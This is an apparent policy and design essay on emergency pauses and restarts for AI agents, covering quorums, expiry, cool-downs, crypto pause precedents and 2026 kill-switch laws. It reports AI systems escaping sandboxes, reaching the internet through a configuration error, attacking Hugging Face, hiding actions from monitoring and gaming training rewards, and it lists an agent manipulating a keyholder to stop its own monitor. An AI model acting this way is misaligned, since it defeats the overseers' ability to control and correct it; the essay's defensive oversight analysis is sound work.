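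The list has to be narrow because almost any proposal can sound safer than the present situation. New software is the hardest case because a patch that fixes one fault may introduce another, and an attacker would describe a harmful patch as an urgent fix. New code for the agents or the verifiers should therefore take the slow route. Restoring a version that staff have already tested is safer, unless it has a flaw that a later version fixed.

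Even changes on the list can cause harm. Lowering a hospital's spending limit may stop a runaway agent but also keep the hospital from buying drugs. A fast change should expire after a set period, such as 48 hours, unless the keyholders confirm it through the normal procedure. Undoing the change early should take the slow route, because it would increase the agents' power again.

People may be unable to use a safe route even when a pause leaves it open. Nechepurenko points out that a borrower who is allowed to close a position during a pause still needs valid evidence, enough money in the system and a working network. The wholesaler's staff likewise need passwords, supplier contacts and enough people on duty to make the cancellations.

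### How OpenAI and Anthropic ended their 2026 pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their training and testing in 2026. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. The companies restarted the paused work mainly when they judged they had met certain conditions.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code. When it began moving workloads to more secure systems, it prioritized safety and alignment research. That order is sensible because this research helps the company decide whether other workloads can resume.

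OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It does not say whether it chose the two weeks in advance, so the pause may have had a fixed length, depended on a condition, or combined the two. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

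Less than three weeks later, a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. This time it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's findings that the agents discovered unknown software flaws, escaped from their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on October 1. The test gave the company much better evidence than waiting 11 days would have, and its results suggest that a restart on a timer alone would have been unsafe.

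The October restart was partial. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave them a route to the internet, so the company resumed training with internet access blocked. It plans to keep the block until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget notes that the company did not say what those improvements would look like, so outsiders cannot judge whether it has met the condition.

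Anthropic's pauses also ended in parts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three of them, which the table sets beside OpenAI's.

| Pause | What ended it | What stayed on hold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training of models for release, two weeks in summer | More secure research systems and wider monitoring; possibly a fixed period | The largest run |
| OpenAI: largest training run, until August 28 | New safety and security requirements | Some smaller runs, as of September 1 |
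| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, September 20 to October 1 | Break-out tests and repairs | Internet access |
| Anthropic: changes to training environments, about a month from April | A new review of every repaired environment | Environments that still had faults |
| Anthropic: cyber tests of unreleased models, after July 30 | New monitoring inside the company; agreed safety practices for outside testers | Nothing that the company mentions |
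| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments, several weeks in summer | A program that detects attempts to escape | Environments awaiting manual review or a newer detector, as of August 31 |

The April freeze shows how a condition can fail. A training environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the model's answers, and a faulty one can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its environments and returned those environments to use only after repairs. But human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now making warnings harder to dismiss. The wholesaler could similarly require a second person, who had no part in the repair, to agree before staff ignore a failed test.

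A restart can begin from a state saved before the problem appeared. In February, Anthropic saw signs that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a copy of the model saved before the behaviour appeared. The wholesaler can likewise restore its agents from an earlier copy if it knows when the fault began.

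In all six cases in the table, the company that paused the work also decided when to resume it. OpenAI did not name the people who approved the restarts in its posts from August 18 and September 1. None of the companies' accounts mentions an outside veto or a public notice before work resumed. OpenAI announced the October restart on October 23, three weeks after training resumed.

Public notice of the restart could have brought useful objections. On October 22, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a separate review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes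 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). With a few days' notice of a restart, such reviewers could ask to check the repairs first. The notice would delay the work, and a company might reasonably refuse to publish details that would help an attacker, but it could share them privately with the reviewers.

Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and company frameworks on AI and found none that fully explains when a halted system may resume. After the government's June order, Anthropic's models returned in stages once the company had trained a filter against the known weakness, but the two sides had to work out those terms during the dispute. A firm that writes its restart conditions before an emergency can make them specific. The wholesaler, for example, could require that "every price is within 2% of the second feed for six hours" instead of that "the price data are safe again",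 which would leave room for argument at 16:00 on a costly day.

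## Limit misuse of the pause

Under the wholesaler's rules so far, any two keyholders can together order a pause and then block the restart for as long as they like, and each day of the pause would cost the firm $1.2 million. The designer has to limit what hostile keyholders can do with a pause without making honest ones afraid to order one.

### Who might want a needless pause

People who misuse a pause need it to last for very different lengths of time, so no single limit works against all of them.

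| Who | Aim | Pause needed | Most useful limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist | Payment for letting the agents restart | Days or weeks | Automatic expiry |
| Competitor | Customers who switch suppliers because of late deliveries | Days | Expiry and a wait before the next pause |
| Disgruntled insider | Revenge | Any length, perhaps repeatedly | A wait before the next pause; removal |
| Government acting for political ends | To punish or pressure the firm | Weeks | Published reasons and outside review |
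| Intruder | To take the firm's security agents offline during a theft | Minutes | Narrow scope |
| Agent that has gained a keyholder's trust | To stop another agent that monitors it | Minutes | Narrow scope; evidence from a separate source |

A mistaken pause order and a malicious one look the same when they reach the payment service, because both carry valid signatures and a plausible reason. Limits on length and scope therefore have to apply to every pause. Intent matters later, when the firm decides whether someone should keep their key. A keyholder who believed a broken monitor has not misused the pause, unlike one who lied in the order or took money from a rival.

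### Expiry and cool-down

An expiry ends a pause automatically after a fixed time. A cool-down is the time a keyholder must wait before using the power again. Suppose two keyholders can pause the agents for at most three days, and each can take part in only one such pause every 30 days. A hostile pair could then stop the agents for 3 days in 30, or 10% of the time. Each pause would cost the wholesaler $3.6 million, compared with $36 million for a full month. That is still far too much to lose every month, so the firm should use the other 27 days to investigate the pair and replace them.

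The 30 days should run from the start of one pause to the start of the next. If the rule allowed one pause per calendar month, the pair could stop the agents for the last three days of January and the first three of February.

The cool-down should also apply to individual keyholders. If one pause blocked all others for 30 days, an attacker could provoke a false alarm, wait for the pause to end, then attack while nobody could order another. With individual cool-downs, the three keyholders who did not order the first pause could still order a second. But if each keyholder is reachable 80% of the time, the two needed for a pause would be available among those three in only 89.6% of emergencies, compared with 99.3% when all five can act. Letting any three keyholders override the cool-down would raise this to 95.7%.

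The one-hour pause that a single keyholder can order needs the same protection, because otherwise one person could order a new one every hour. Allowing each keyholder one such pause every 30 days limits the damage from one person to about $50,000 a month. While that keyholder waits to be able to order another, the first reply from the remaining four takes five minutes on average instead of four, and the extra minute would cost about $33,000 in a real emergency.

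Three days is enough for the repair and timelock in the running example, which together took less than 38 hours. If a veto had cancelled the restart at the last minute, the engineers would have had about ten hours to make a second repair and still complete a new 24-hour delay before the pause expired. If a danger lasts longer than three days, the pause must be renewed, and a wider quorum should have to approve the renewal.

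### Lido's single-use pause

Lido pools customers' ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, to earn rewards. For several years it relied on a pause called GateSeal, which three of six keyholders could trigger to stop withdrawals. Under the original limits in *Lido V2 GateSeal Committee*, the keyholders could use the pause only once, it ended automatically after six days, and if they never used it, their power to pause lapsed on May 1, 2024. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* describes a later version with an 11-day pause.

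The single-use rule prevented a hostile committee from pausing contracts repeatedly. But one use also ended the committee's power to pause any contract that the same GateSeal covered. If the keyholders had paused only one contract, the others would have had no protection until Lido's token holders voted to install a new GateSeal. An attacker could exploit such a rule by causing a small emergency before a large one.

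In May 2026 the token holders approved replacing GateSeals with CircuitBreaker, according to Lido DAO's *Transition from GateSeals to CircuitBreaker*. A committee that pauses one contract now loses only its power to pause that contract. According to Lido's *CircuitBreaker*, the committee cannot lift a pause, and it loses its power to pause if it does not send a test transaction at least once a year. Only a full vote can restore a power that the committee has used or let lapse.

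The new pause lasts 21 days. The proposal for the change, *CircuitBreaker*, bases this length on how long the token holders might take to act. They may need two five-day votes and then a four-day delay, which leaves seven days to study the problem. A designer can use the same method by finding out how long the wider group needs to reach a decision and making the pause longer than that.

Nobody triggered GateSeal in its first three years. Its limits therefore did no visible harm, but they also went untested against a hostile committee or in a real emergency.

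For the wholesaler, a cool-down is safer than a single-use rule because the keyholder's power returns automatically. Under a single-use rule, someone must restore it, and the firm might discover during the next emergency that nobody had.

### Balancer's expired pause periods

GateSeal's expiry date ended the power to order a pause, which is more dangerous than ending a pause already in force. In November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error to steal from Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange whose users trade against shared pools of money. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) cites one estimate that the loss was about $128 million.

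Balancer could pause a pool only for a limited period after its creation. That period had ended for the older version 5 pools. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that an emergency system began to act within 20 minutes of the first alert. A minute later, it had frozen every version 6 pool that Balancer could pause. ForkLog, citing the developers, says most of the damage was in the version 5 pools. BlockSec adds that copycat attackers exploited the flaw because nobody could halt trading.

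Balancer had already recognised the problem in *Payload PR*, an earlier proposal for the version 6 pools, which says Balancer could have prevented all losses in a previous incident if it had been able to pause every affected pool. The proposal gave the new pools a four-year period in which they could be paused, with a buffer of 180 days. Balancer's *Vault Constants (defined in code)* explains that if developers find a flaw on the last day and pause the system, such a buffer lets the pause continue while they repair it. These changes did not help the old pools, which still held customers' money.

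The wholesaler should not set an end date for the power to pause. Old agents can be as dangerous as new ones, and staff may understand them less well after the people who built them have left. If the bank's contract required it to act on pause orders only in the first year, the agents could still spend money in the second year with no emergency stop at the bank.

The firm can instead test each keyholder's key regularly and replace anyone who does not respond. It should not automatically remove a keyholder's power to pause, as Lido does, because a fault in the test system could cancel all five pause keys in the same week.

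### Deposits and MakerDAO's emergency shutdown

A nonrefundable deposit makes misuse expensive. MakerDAO, which issued a digital dollar, let holders of its voting token, MKR, shut down the whole system by depositing enough tokens, which the system destroyed immediately. MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting* (May 2022) proposed raising the required amount from 100,000 to 150,000 MKR.

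*Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold* calculates whether an attacker could profit from a shutdown at the higher threshold of 150,000 MKR. The attacker borrows 110,000 MKR, sells them at $1,500 each, forces a shutdown, then buys them back at $75 each to repay the loan. These trades earn about $157 million, but forcing the shutdown requires destroying 150,000 MKR, which costs $225 million, so the attacker loses about $68 million. At the old threshold of 100,000 MKR, the shutdown would have cost $150 million, and the attacker would have made almost $7 million.

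The deposit did little to deter anyone who did not care about the cost, such as a hostile state. It also discouraged honest use, because someone who learned of a critical flaw had a financial reason to sell their MKR before the price fell rather than destroy it to protect everyone else. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* warns that depositors lost their tokens even if the shutdown never took place, and that a refund was not guaranteed, though possible. If deposits accumulated slowly, MakerDAO's other voters could see them and disable the shutdown before it was triggered.

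The 2022 analysis suggested that MakerDAO consider disabling the shutdown. MakerDAO, now called Sky, did so in May 2025 by setting the required amount to infinity, as Sky (2025) proposed. The change was part of a move to a new voting token, and the proposal gave no separate reason for it, so the voters may not have had the problem with deposits in mind.

A deposit would work badly for the wholesaler too. If a competitor would gain a tenth of what a three-day pause costs the wholesaler, it could offer a keyholder a bribe of up to $360,000. Few employees could afford a deposit that large. A deposit of $5,000 would not prevent the bribe, but it might make an honest keyholder hesitate at 02:10. The audit firm is the only keyholder that could bear a large penalty, and its contract can make it liable for deliberate misuse.

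### Narrow powers

Time limits on a pause do not help against an intruder who needs only 40 minutes to copy the customer database. If the wholesaler also runs agents that look for intrusions, a one-hour pause should not include them. Two keyholders should have to approve a pause of the security agents, and people should take over the monitoring before that pause begins. If the security agents are dangerous, this rule delays the halt by a few minutes. The wholesaler could shorten the delay by keeping a simple monitoring program ready.

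A pause key should also not let its holder do anything permanent, such as deleting an agent or its records. Balancer's *Emergency subDAO* describes how Balancer took away its emergency keyholders' power to permanently disable one function. The keyholders did not need that power in an emergency, and an attacker with their keys could have used it to cause lasting harm. Balancer also lowered its emergency quorum from four of seven keyholders to three so that they could respond faster, which is easier to justify when the keys can do less damage.

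### Reasons, review and removal

Each pause order already includes a reason, which the wholesaler should send to all the keyholders at once and to affected suppliers within a day. A keyholder acting for a competitor, or an official acting for political ends, would then have to give an explanation that others could check. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a switch could cause economic harm if someone triggers it too aggressively or without clear standards. An attacker may learn what the firm knows from the published reasons, so the firm should withhold technical details until it has repaired the fault.

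A review after each pause can find misuse that nobody noticed at the time. The reviewer should be someone who neither runs the agents nor approved the pause. If the audit firm approved it, another firm should do the review. The reviewer should judge the decision by what the keyholder knew at 02:22, because even a sensible decision can turn out to be wrong.

Removing a keyholder stops that person from misusing the pause again, but two hostile keyholders could block their own removal, because any change to the list of keys requires four approvals. The wholesaler therefore needs a way to remove them without the keyholders' approval. It could use the backup key shared by its bank, lawyer and board, with the one-week wait described earlier.

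Lido DAO's *LIP-28* describes a similar arrangement for deadlocks, in which a Tiebreaker Committee of three separate groups can act only if two of them agree. The committee can lift a pause only if the normal decision process has been stuck for a long time or cannot finish because of the pause itself.

A chief executive might also try to have keyholders removed for being willing to pause profitable agents. The board should have to obtain a written finding of misuse from the reviewer before it removes a keyholder, and should name a replacement when it does.

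### Protecting honest keyholders

Penalties and reviews can cause missed pauses. For the firm, a one-hour pause is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 0.5% chance of being real. But keyholders also consider the consequences for themselves. A keyholder whose career would suffer equally from a needless pause and a missed one has a reason to wait until the danger is more likely than not.

The same formula shows how large the penalty for a needless pause can be without raising the threshold. Suppose missing a real danger would cost the keyholder $100,000 in lost pay. To keep the threshold at 0.5%, a needless pause must then be no worse for the keyholder than losing about $500. Several days of hostile questioning could easily feel worse than losing $500.

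Limits on the pause itself, unlike penalties, make keyholders less afraid to use it. *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle* argues that a false alarm would do limited harm, because the keyholders could stop only withdrawals and only for a short time. A keyholder who knows that a mistake will cost the firm $50,000 has less to fear than one whose mistake might cost it millions. The designer should therefore rely mainly on expiry and narrow scope, and reserve penalties for proven misuse.

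The wholesaler can protect good-faith pauses by promising in writing not to discipline or sue a keyholder who followed the procedure, gave an honest reason and had no private interest in the pause. The promise would also cover the keyholder's legal costs if a supplier sued. The wholesaler should have to prove bad faith, because a keyholder cannot easily prove that they meant well. It should review alarms that nobody acted on as well as pauses, because otherwise keyholders could avoid scrutiny by doing nothing.

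Full legal immunity would go further by preventing anyone from suing the keyholder. The case for it is that an employee has only minutes to decide and cannot pay for a $3 million mistake. Even a lawsuit that fails can be long and expensive. But immunity would also protect careless keyholders who never looked at the evidence, and hostile ones whose motives nobody could prove. If it also covered the firm, customers could not recover their losses, which matters most when a model provider pauses thousands of customers' agents.

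The better arrangement for the wholesaler is to protect the keyholder from personal liability and leave the keyholder's firm liable. Keyholders can then act without risking their savings, and the firm still has a reason to train them and repair its monitors. The protection should not cover lies, bribes or threats to pause. If the agent controls drug pumps, the protection should also depend on the keyholder handing over to the simpler controller before pausing the agent.

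### When an expiring pause becomes an unapproved restart

Automatic expiry conflicts with the delayed restart. If the wholesaler's pause lapses after three days, its agents resume without the four approvals or the timelock. A manager who wanted to restart a dangerous system would only have to prevent a decision until then. Expiry could also cut a timelock short. If four keyholders approved a restart after 60 hours, the pause would lapse 12 hours before the 24-hour timelock ended.

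Lido says its contracts resume automatically unless token holders vote to extend the pause. This protects customers from a committee that wants to lock up their money, but Lido accepts the risk that a contract could reopen before developers have repaired it.

One solution is to let a larger quorum extend the pause. Lido used this method when a separate procedure, which lets customers delay token holders' decisions, might have kept the token holders from voting in time. Five of the six GateSeal keyholders could then make a temporary pause indefinite. A hostile group of three could start a pause but not extend it. However, any two keyholders could end a necessary pause by refusing to extend it or failing to respond.

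If the wholesaler required four of its five keyholders to renew the pause, any two could likewise cause a restart by doing nothing. If it required three, causing a restart this way would take three people. Keyholders can plan for this vote, so suppose each is available 95% of the time. At least three would then be available in 99.9% of cases, and at least four in 97.7%. If the danger is still present and a failed renewal costs $10 million, the expected loss is about $12,000 when three approvals are required and $226,000 when four are required. The wholesaler should therefore require three.

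Renewals can also become a habit. Elem and Talmon point out that Israel has repeatedly renewed its general state of emergency since 1948, partly because other laws depend on it. Each renewal at the wholesaler should last no more than three days and require new evidence. After two renewals, any further renewal should also require the board's agreement.

The other option is to let the pause expire into a restricted mode. All 300 agents would then resume under the spending limit used in the watch period after a restart, which is twice the normal amount. The table compares the hourly cost of each outcome after three days.

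| Outcome | If the agents are sound | If the runaway fault remains |
|---|---|---|
| The pause continues | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| The agents resume without limits | $0 | $2 million |
| The agents resume in restricted mode | Close to $0 | About $50,000 |

If the chance that a fault remains is above 2.5%, an unrestricted restart causes greater losses on average than continuing the pause. The restricted mode causes no greater loss than the pause, whether or not a fault remains. It also gives an extortionist little leverage, because the agents can still do most of their normal work.

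These figures apply only to faults that raise spending. For a data leak, the restricted mode should be the restart's read-only stage. But the agents buy nothing in that stage, so hostile keyholders could still cost the firm $50,000 an hour by claiming that data were at risk.

The wholesaler can combine the two methods so that two hostile keyholders alone cannot keep the agents idle and nobody can restore the agents' full powers by waiting. If three keyholders renew the pause before it expires, all the agents stay stopped. Otherwise, the agents resume under the spending limit, and returning to full operation still requires four approvals and the timelock. Two keyholders can veto the full restart but not the restricted mode. When a pause over a data leak expires, the agents enter the read-only stage only if the auditor has confirmed evidence of the leak.

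## Check who may order a pause under the law

The wholesaler can choose its own keyholders, but a public authority may also be able to stop its agents or the model they run on. The designer should find out which authorities have that power, what they must show before using it, and how their orders end. There may be few rules on this. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and frameworks from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding stop requirements, and none of the forty has complete rules on how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when to restart.

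### The EU AI Act

Three provisions of the European Union's AI Act are relevant to a pause. Article 14(4)(e) covers high-risk systems, such as those that help run power grids or medical devices. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. Perez objects that this leaves the hard questions open, including who may stop the system, what counts as a safe state and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. A firm could satisfy the provision with one operator and one button. It could also use a quorum, but it would probably have to show that the quorum can act quickly enough.

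Article 26(5) applies to deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. A deployer with reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. This duty can conflict with a quorum rule. Suppose a hospital's security lead has good evidence that the agent controlling its drug pumps is unsafe, but no second keyholder answers the phone. The hospital may have a legal duty to suspend the agent and no way to do so under its own rules. Letting one keyholder order a short pause, as the wholesaler does, gives the hospital time to reach the others.

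Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

The Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026, but the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, postponed those duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as power grids, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that restocks a warehouse appears to fall into neither group, so the wholesaler would probably have no duty under the Act to stop it even after those dates.

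### The US order to Anthropic

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems. An executive order of June 2026 recognises the risks of advanced models and agents, but Perez notes that it doesn't say who may halt a system. A week after the president signed it, the government halted two models by other means.

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On June 12, the Commerce Department used an export-control order to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, including those who worked at Anthropic. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not single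 out foreign users, so it withdrew both versions.

The government justified the order by citing a demonstrated bypass of the model's safeguards. That is a serious concern for a model that can find and exploit software flaws, and a working bypass can spread faster than regulators normally act. But the government published neither the order nor a specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the pause was wrongful.

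The case shows how a single authority can work. The department needed no second approval, so it could act quickly without having to convince anyone else. Its order also stopped far more than it specified. The users who lost access included the cyber-defenders for whom Anthropic had built the less restricted version.

By June 26 the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 with a filter to block the bypass. Anthropic's customers could not have planned for this staged return, because the order had no published conditions for a restart.

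If the wholesaler's agents had run on Fable 5 with no substitute, 19 idle days would have cost the firm about $23 million. With a second model provider, the firm would have avoided most of that cost, but both providers would then have to enforce the wholesaler's own pauses.

Governments can also delay a model without issuing an order. In the same month, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary agreements. Such a request may leave a company with nothing to appeal.

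### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a dedicated power to order a stop. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23. It would cover AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices, but only if the company offers the system to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The wholesaler would not be covered because it only uses agents for its own purchasing, though its model provider might be.

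Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, or others in proportion to the danger, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, which means one of the following:

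- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The $100 million damage threshold is high for an emergency control. The wholesaler's runaway ordering, at $2 million an hour, would take 50 hours to reach it. The other three findings require no minimum damage, but they may not fit agents that buy too much because their price data are wrong. The Secretary must also find that an incident has already occurred, whereas the wholesaler's keyholders can act on a small chance that an alarm is real.

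The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, which could include the attack on Hugging Face. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill in response to that attack, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). But Lieu's copy of the text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says the breach began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer might argue that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment. Even so, the bill probably wouldn't cover an unreleased model, because it has no outside users and earns no revenue.

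A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider it, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Customers have no right to petition under the bill. A company that disobeys an emergency order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

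Under the bill, the Secretary must consult two other officials but can order a stop without their agreement. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order, because the department would have no direct access to its servers. There is no special channel for sending the order, so if agents had taken over the company's email, the department would need another way to reach its staff.

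The bill usefully requires the company to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and operating records as evidence, and requires the department to verify that the company has complied. But the bill has no procedure for lifting an order. If engineers repair the fault on the third day, the 48 hours for asking the Secretary to reconsider will have passed, and the bill doesn't specify what evidence would justify a restart or who must assess it.

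PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* reports that by October 19 the bill had twelve cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and had not received a recorded vote in either chamber. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on January 3, when Democrats will take control of both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for mandatory kill switches but says divided government makes the timing of any law uncertain.

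### The AI Emergency Button Act

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would have developers of advanced models install a kill switch and decide for themselves when to use it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. Paul feared that such a broad rule would reach search engines and software that checks drug prescriptions, and he proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study could cause delay.

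Kennedy's bill would deal with a company that is willing to stop its model but has not built a way to do so. It would not help if the company could stop the model but chose to keep it running. Kennedy did not describe any shared authority or any conditions for a restart.

### California's proposals

California has come closer than Congress to a rule on restarting. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. He returned to the idea after the attacks by AI agents, with an order on September 18, 2026 that gave state officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. The order did not require anyone to install a kill switch, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

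UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises the resulting proposals. State officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would stay in force during court review, but the developer could ask the court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate each case.

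The power is meant for cases where a developer cannot or will not contain the danger, according to Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. This makes the state a backup for the company's own keyholders. Officials could also act before anyone is harmed, which the Secretary could not do under the House bill.

The restart condition is still too weak. If a developer cuts a dangerous agent's internet connection, the imminent danger may pass, but the fault remains, and the agent could become dangerous again when the connection returns. A better rule would let the agent resume in stages, as at the wholesaler, after someone independent has checked the repair.

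These proposals have no legal force. In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. The legislature returns on December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it does not give the state power to stop a model.

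The table compares the measures by the two questions that matter most to the wholesaler's design.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides to stop | Must several parties agree? | When may the system restart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | The system's overseers | No | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | The organisation using the system | No | Not specified |
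| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | European Commission | No outside body has to agree | Not specified |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Secretary of Homeland Security | No, but the Secretary must consult two officials | Not specified |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked in September | The developer | None described | None described |
| California proposals | Not yet law | State officials, subject to court review | None described | When the imminent danger has passed |

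The three EU provisions and the House bill also do not require an out-of-band channel, and press accounts of the other two measures mention no such requirement. A firm that wants a quorum, a separate channel and a timelocked restart therefore has to write those rules itself.

### The case for a government switch

Lieu argues that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down dangerous models. Without a law for this purpose, officials have to rely on a company's cooperation or adapt a power meant for something else, such as export control. Such a law could specify what officials must show and how a company can appeal. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, MacKenzie writes that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports the bill as a way to keep humans in control.

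Supporters also doubt that companies will stop a profitable system themselves. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord AI executives signed with President Trump in September relies mainly on voluntary measures. Outside auditors may not be fully independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them. California's experts suggest that the state could assign auditors to companies instead.

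The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument only partly. OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June that a suspicious test did not have to stop, and an official with no stake in the test might have decided otherwise. But the official would have had to know about the alert. Under the House bill, a company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. California's experts would cut that period to 48 hours for critical incidents. At the wholesaler's rate of loss, a company would lose $96 million in 48 hours and $720 million in 15 days. Officials with the power to order a stop can do little in an emergency unless they receive alarms much sooner.

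### What Perez's incident study adds

Perez's study of 1,213 AI incidents offers some evidence on whether missing authority is the main problem. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded the incidents under rules he had fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the incidents, nobody stopped the system. For these, the analysis also covered whether a stop had been possible and what was missing.

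The missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, such as a person with authority to intervene, and mostly technical for physical harms and agents. If this is right, a law that did no more than authorise officials to give orders would do little for agents like the wholesaler's, because nobody could carry out many of the orders. Perez therefore proposes both a duty to maintain a working stop at each place where someone can halt an agent and emergency powers over infrastructure such as computing services.

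Fixing the coding rules beforehand makes it harder to adjust the categories to suit a conclusion, and using a second model reduces the effect of one model's quirks. But both models can make the same mistake when they read the same incomplete report. A company may quietly switch off a faulty system, and a news story may mention only the harm. If one in ten incidents coded as having no stop actually had one, the share with no stop would fall from 80% to 72%.

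The judgement about what was missing is less certain than the count, because it concerns something that did not happen. Two models may both classify a company as lacking the technical means to stop an agent without having had access to the company's systems. Engineers who know those systems could check a sample of the cases. The 80% is also not a rate of missed pauses, because in some incidents, such as a single false answer from a chatbot, the harm may have been complete before anyone had a reason to stop the system.

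### The case against a government switch

Critics point out that an ordered shutdown could harm people who depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns of problems for businesses that need continuous service. The House bill partly addresses this by requiring the department, when it writes its rules, to consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and gentler measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version. These measures help only if they are ready beforehand. For example, a hospital cannot move to a backup system during an emergency if its staff have never set one up.

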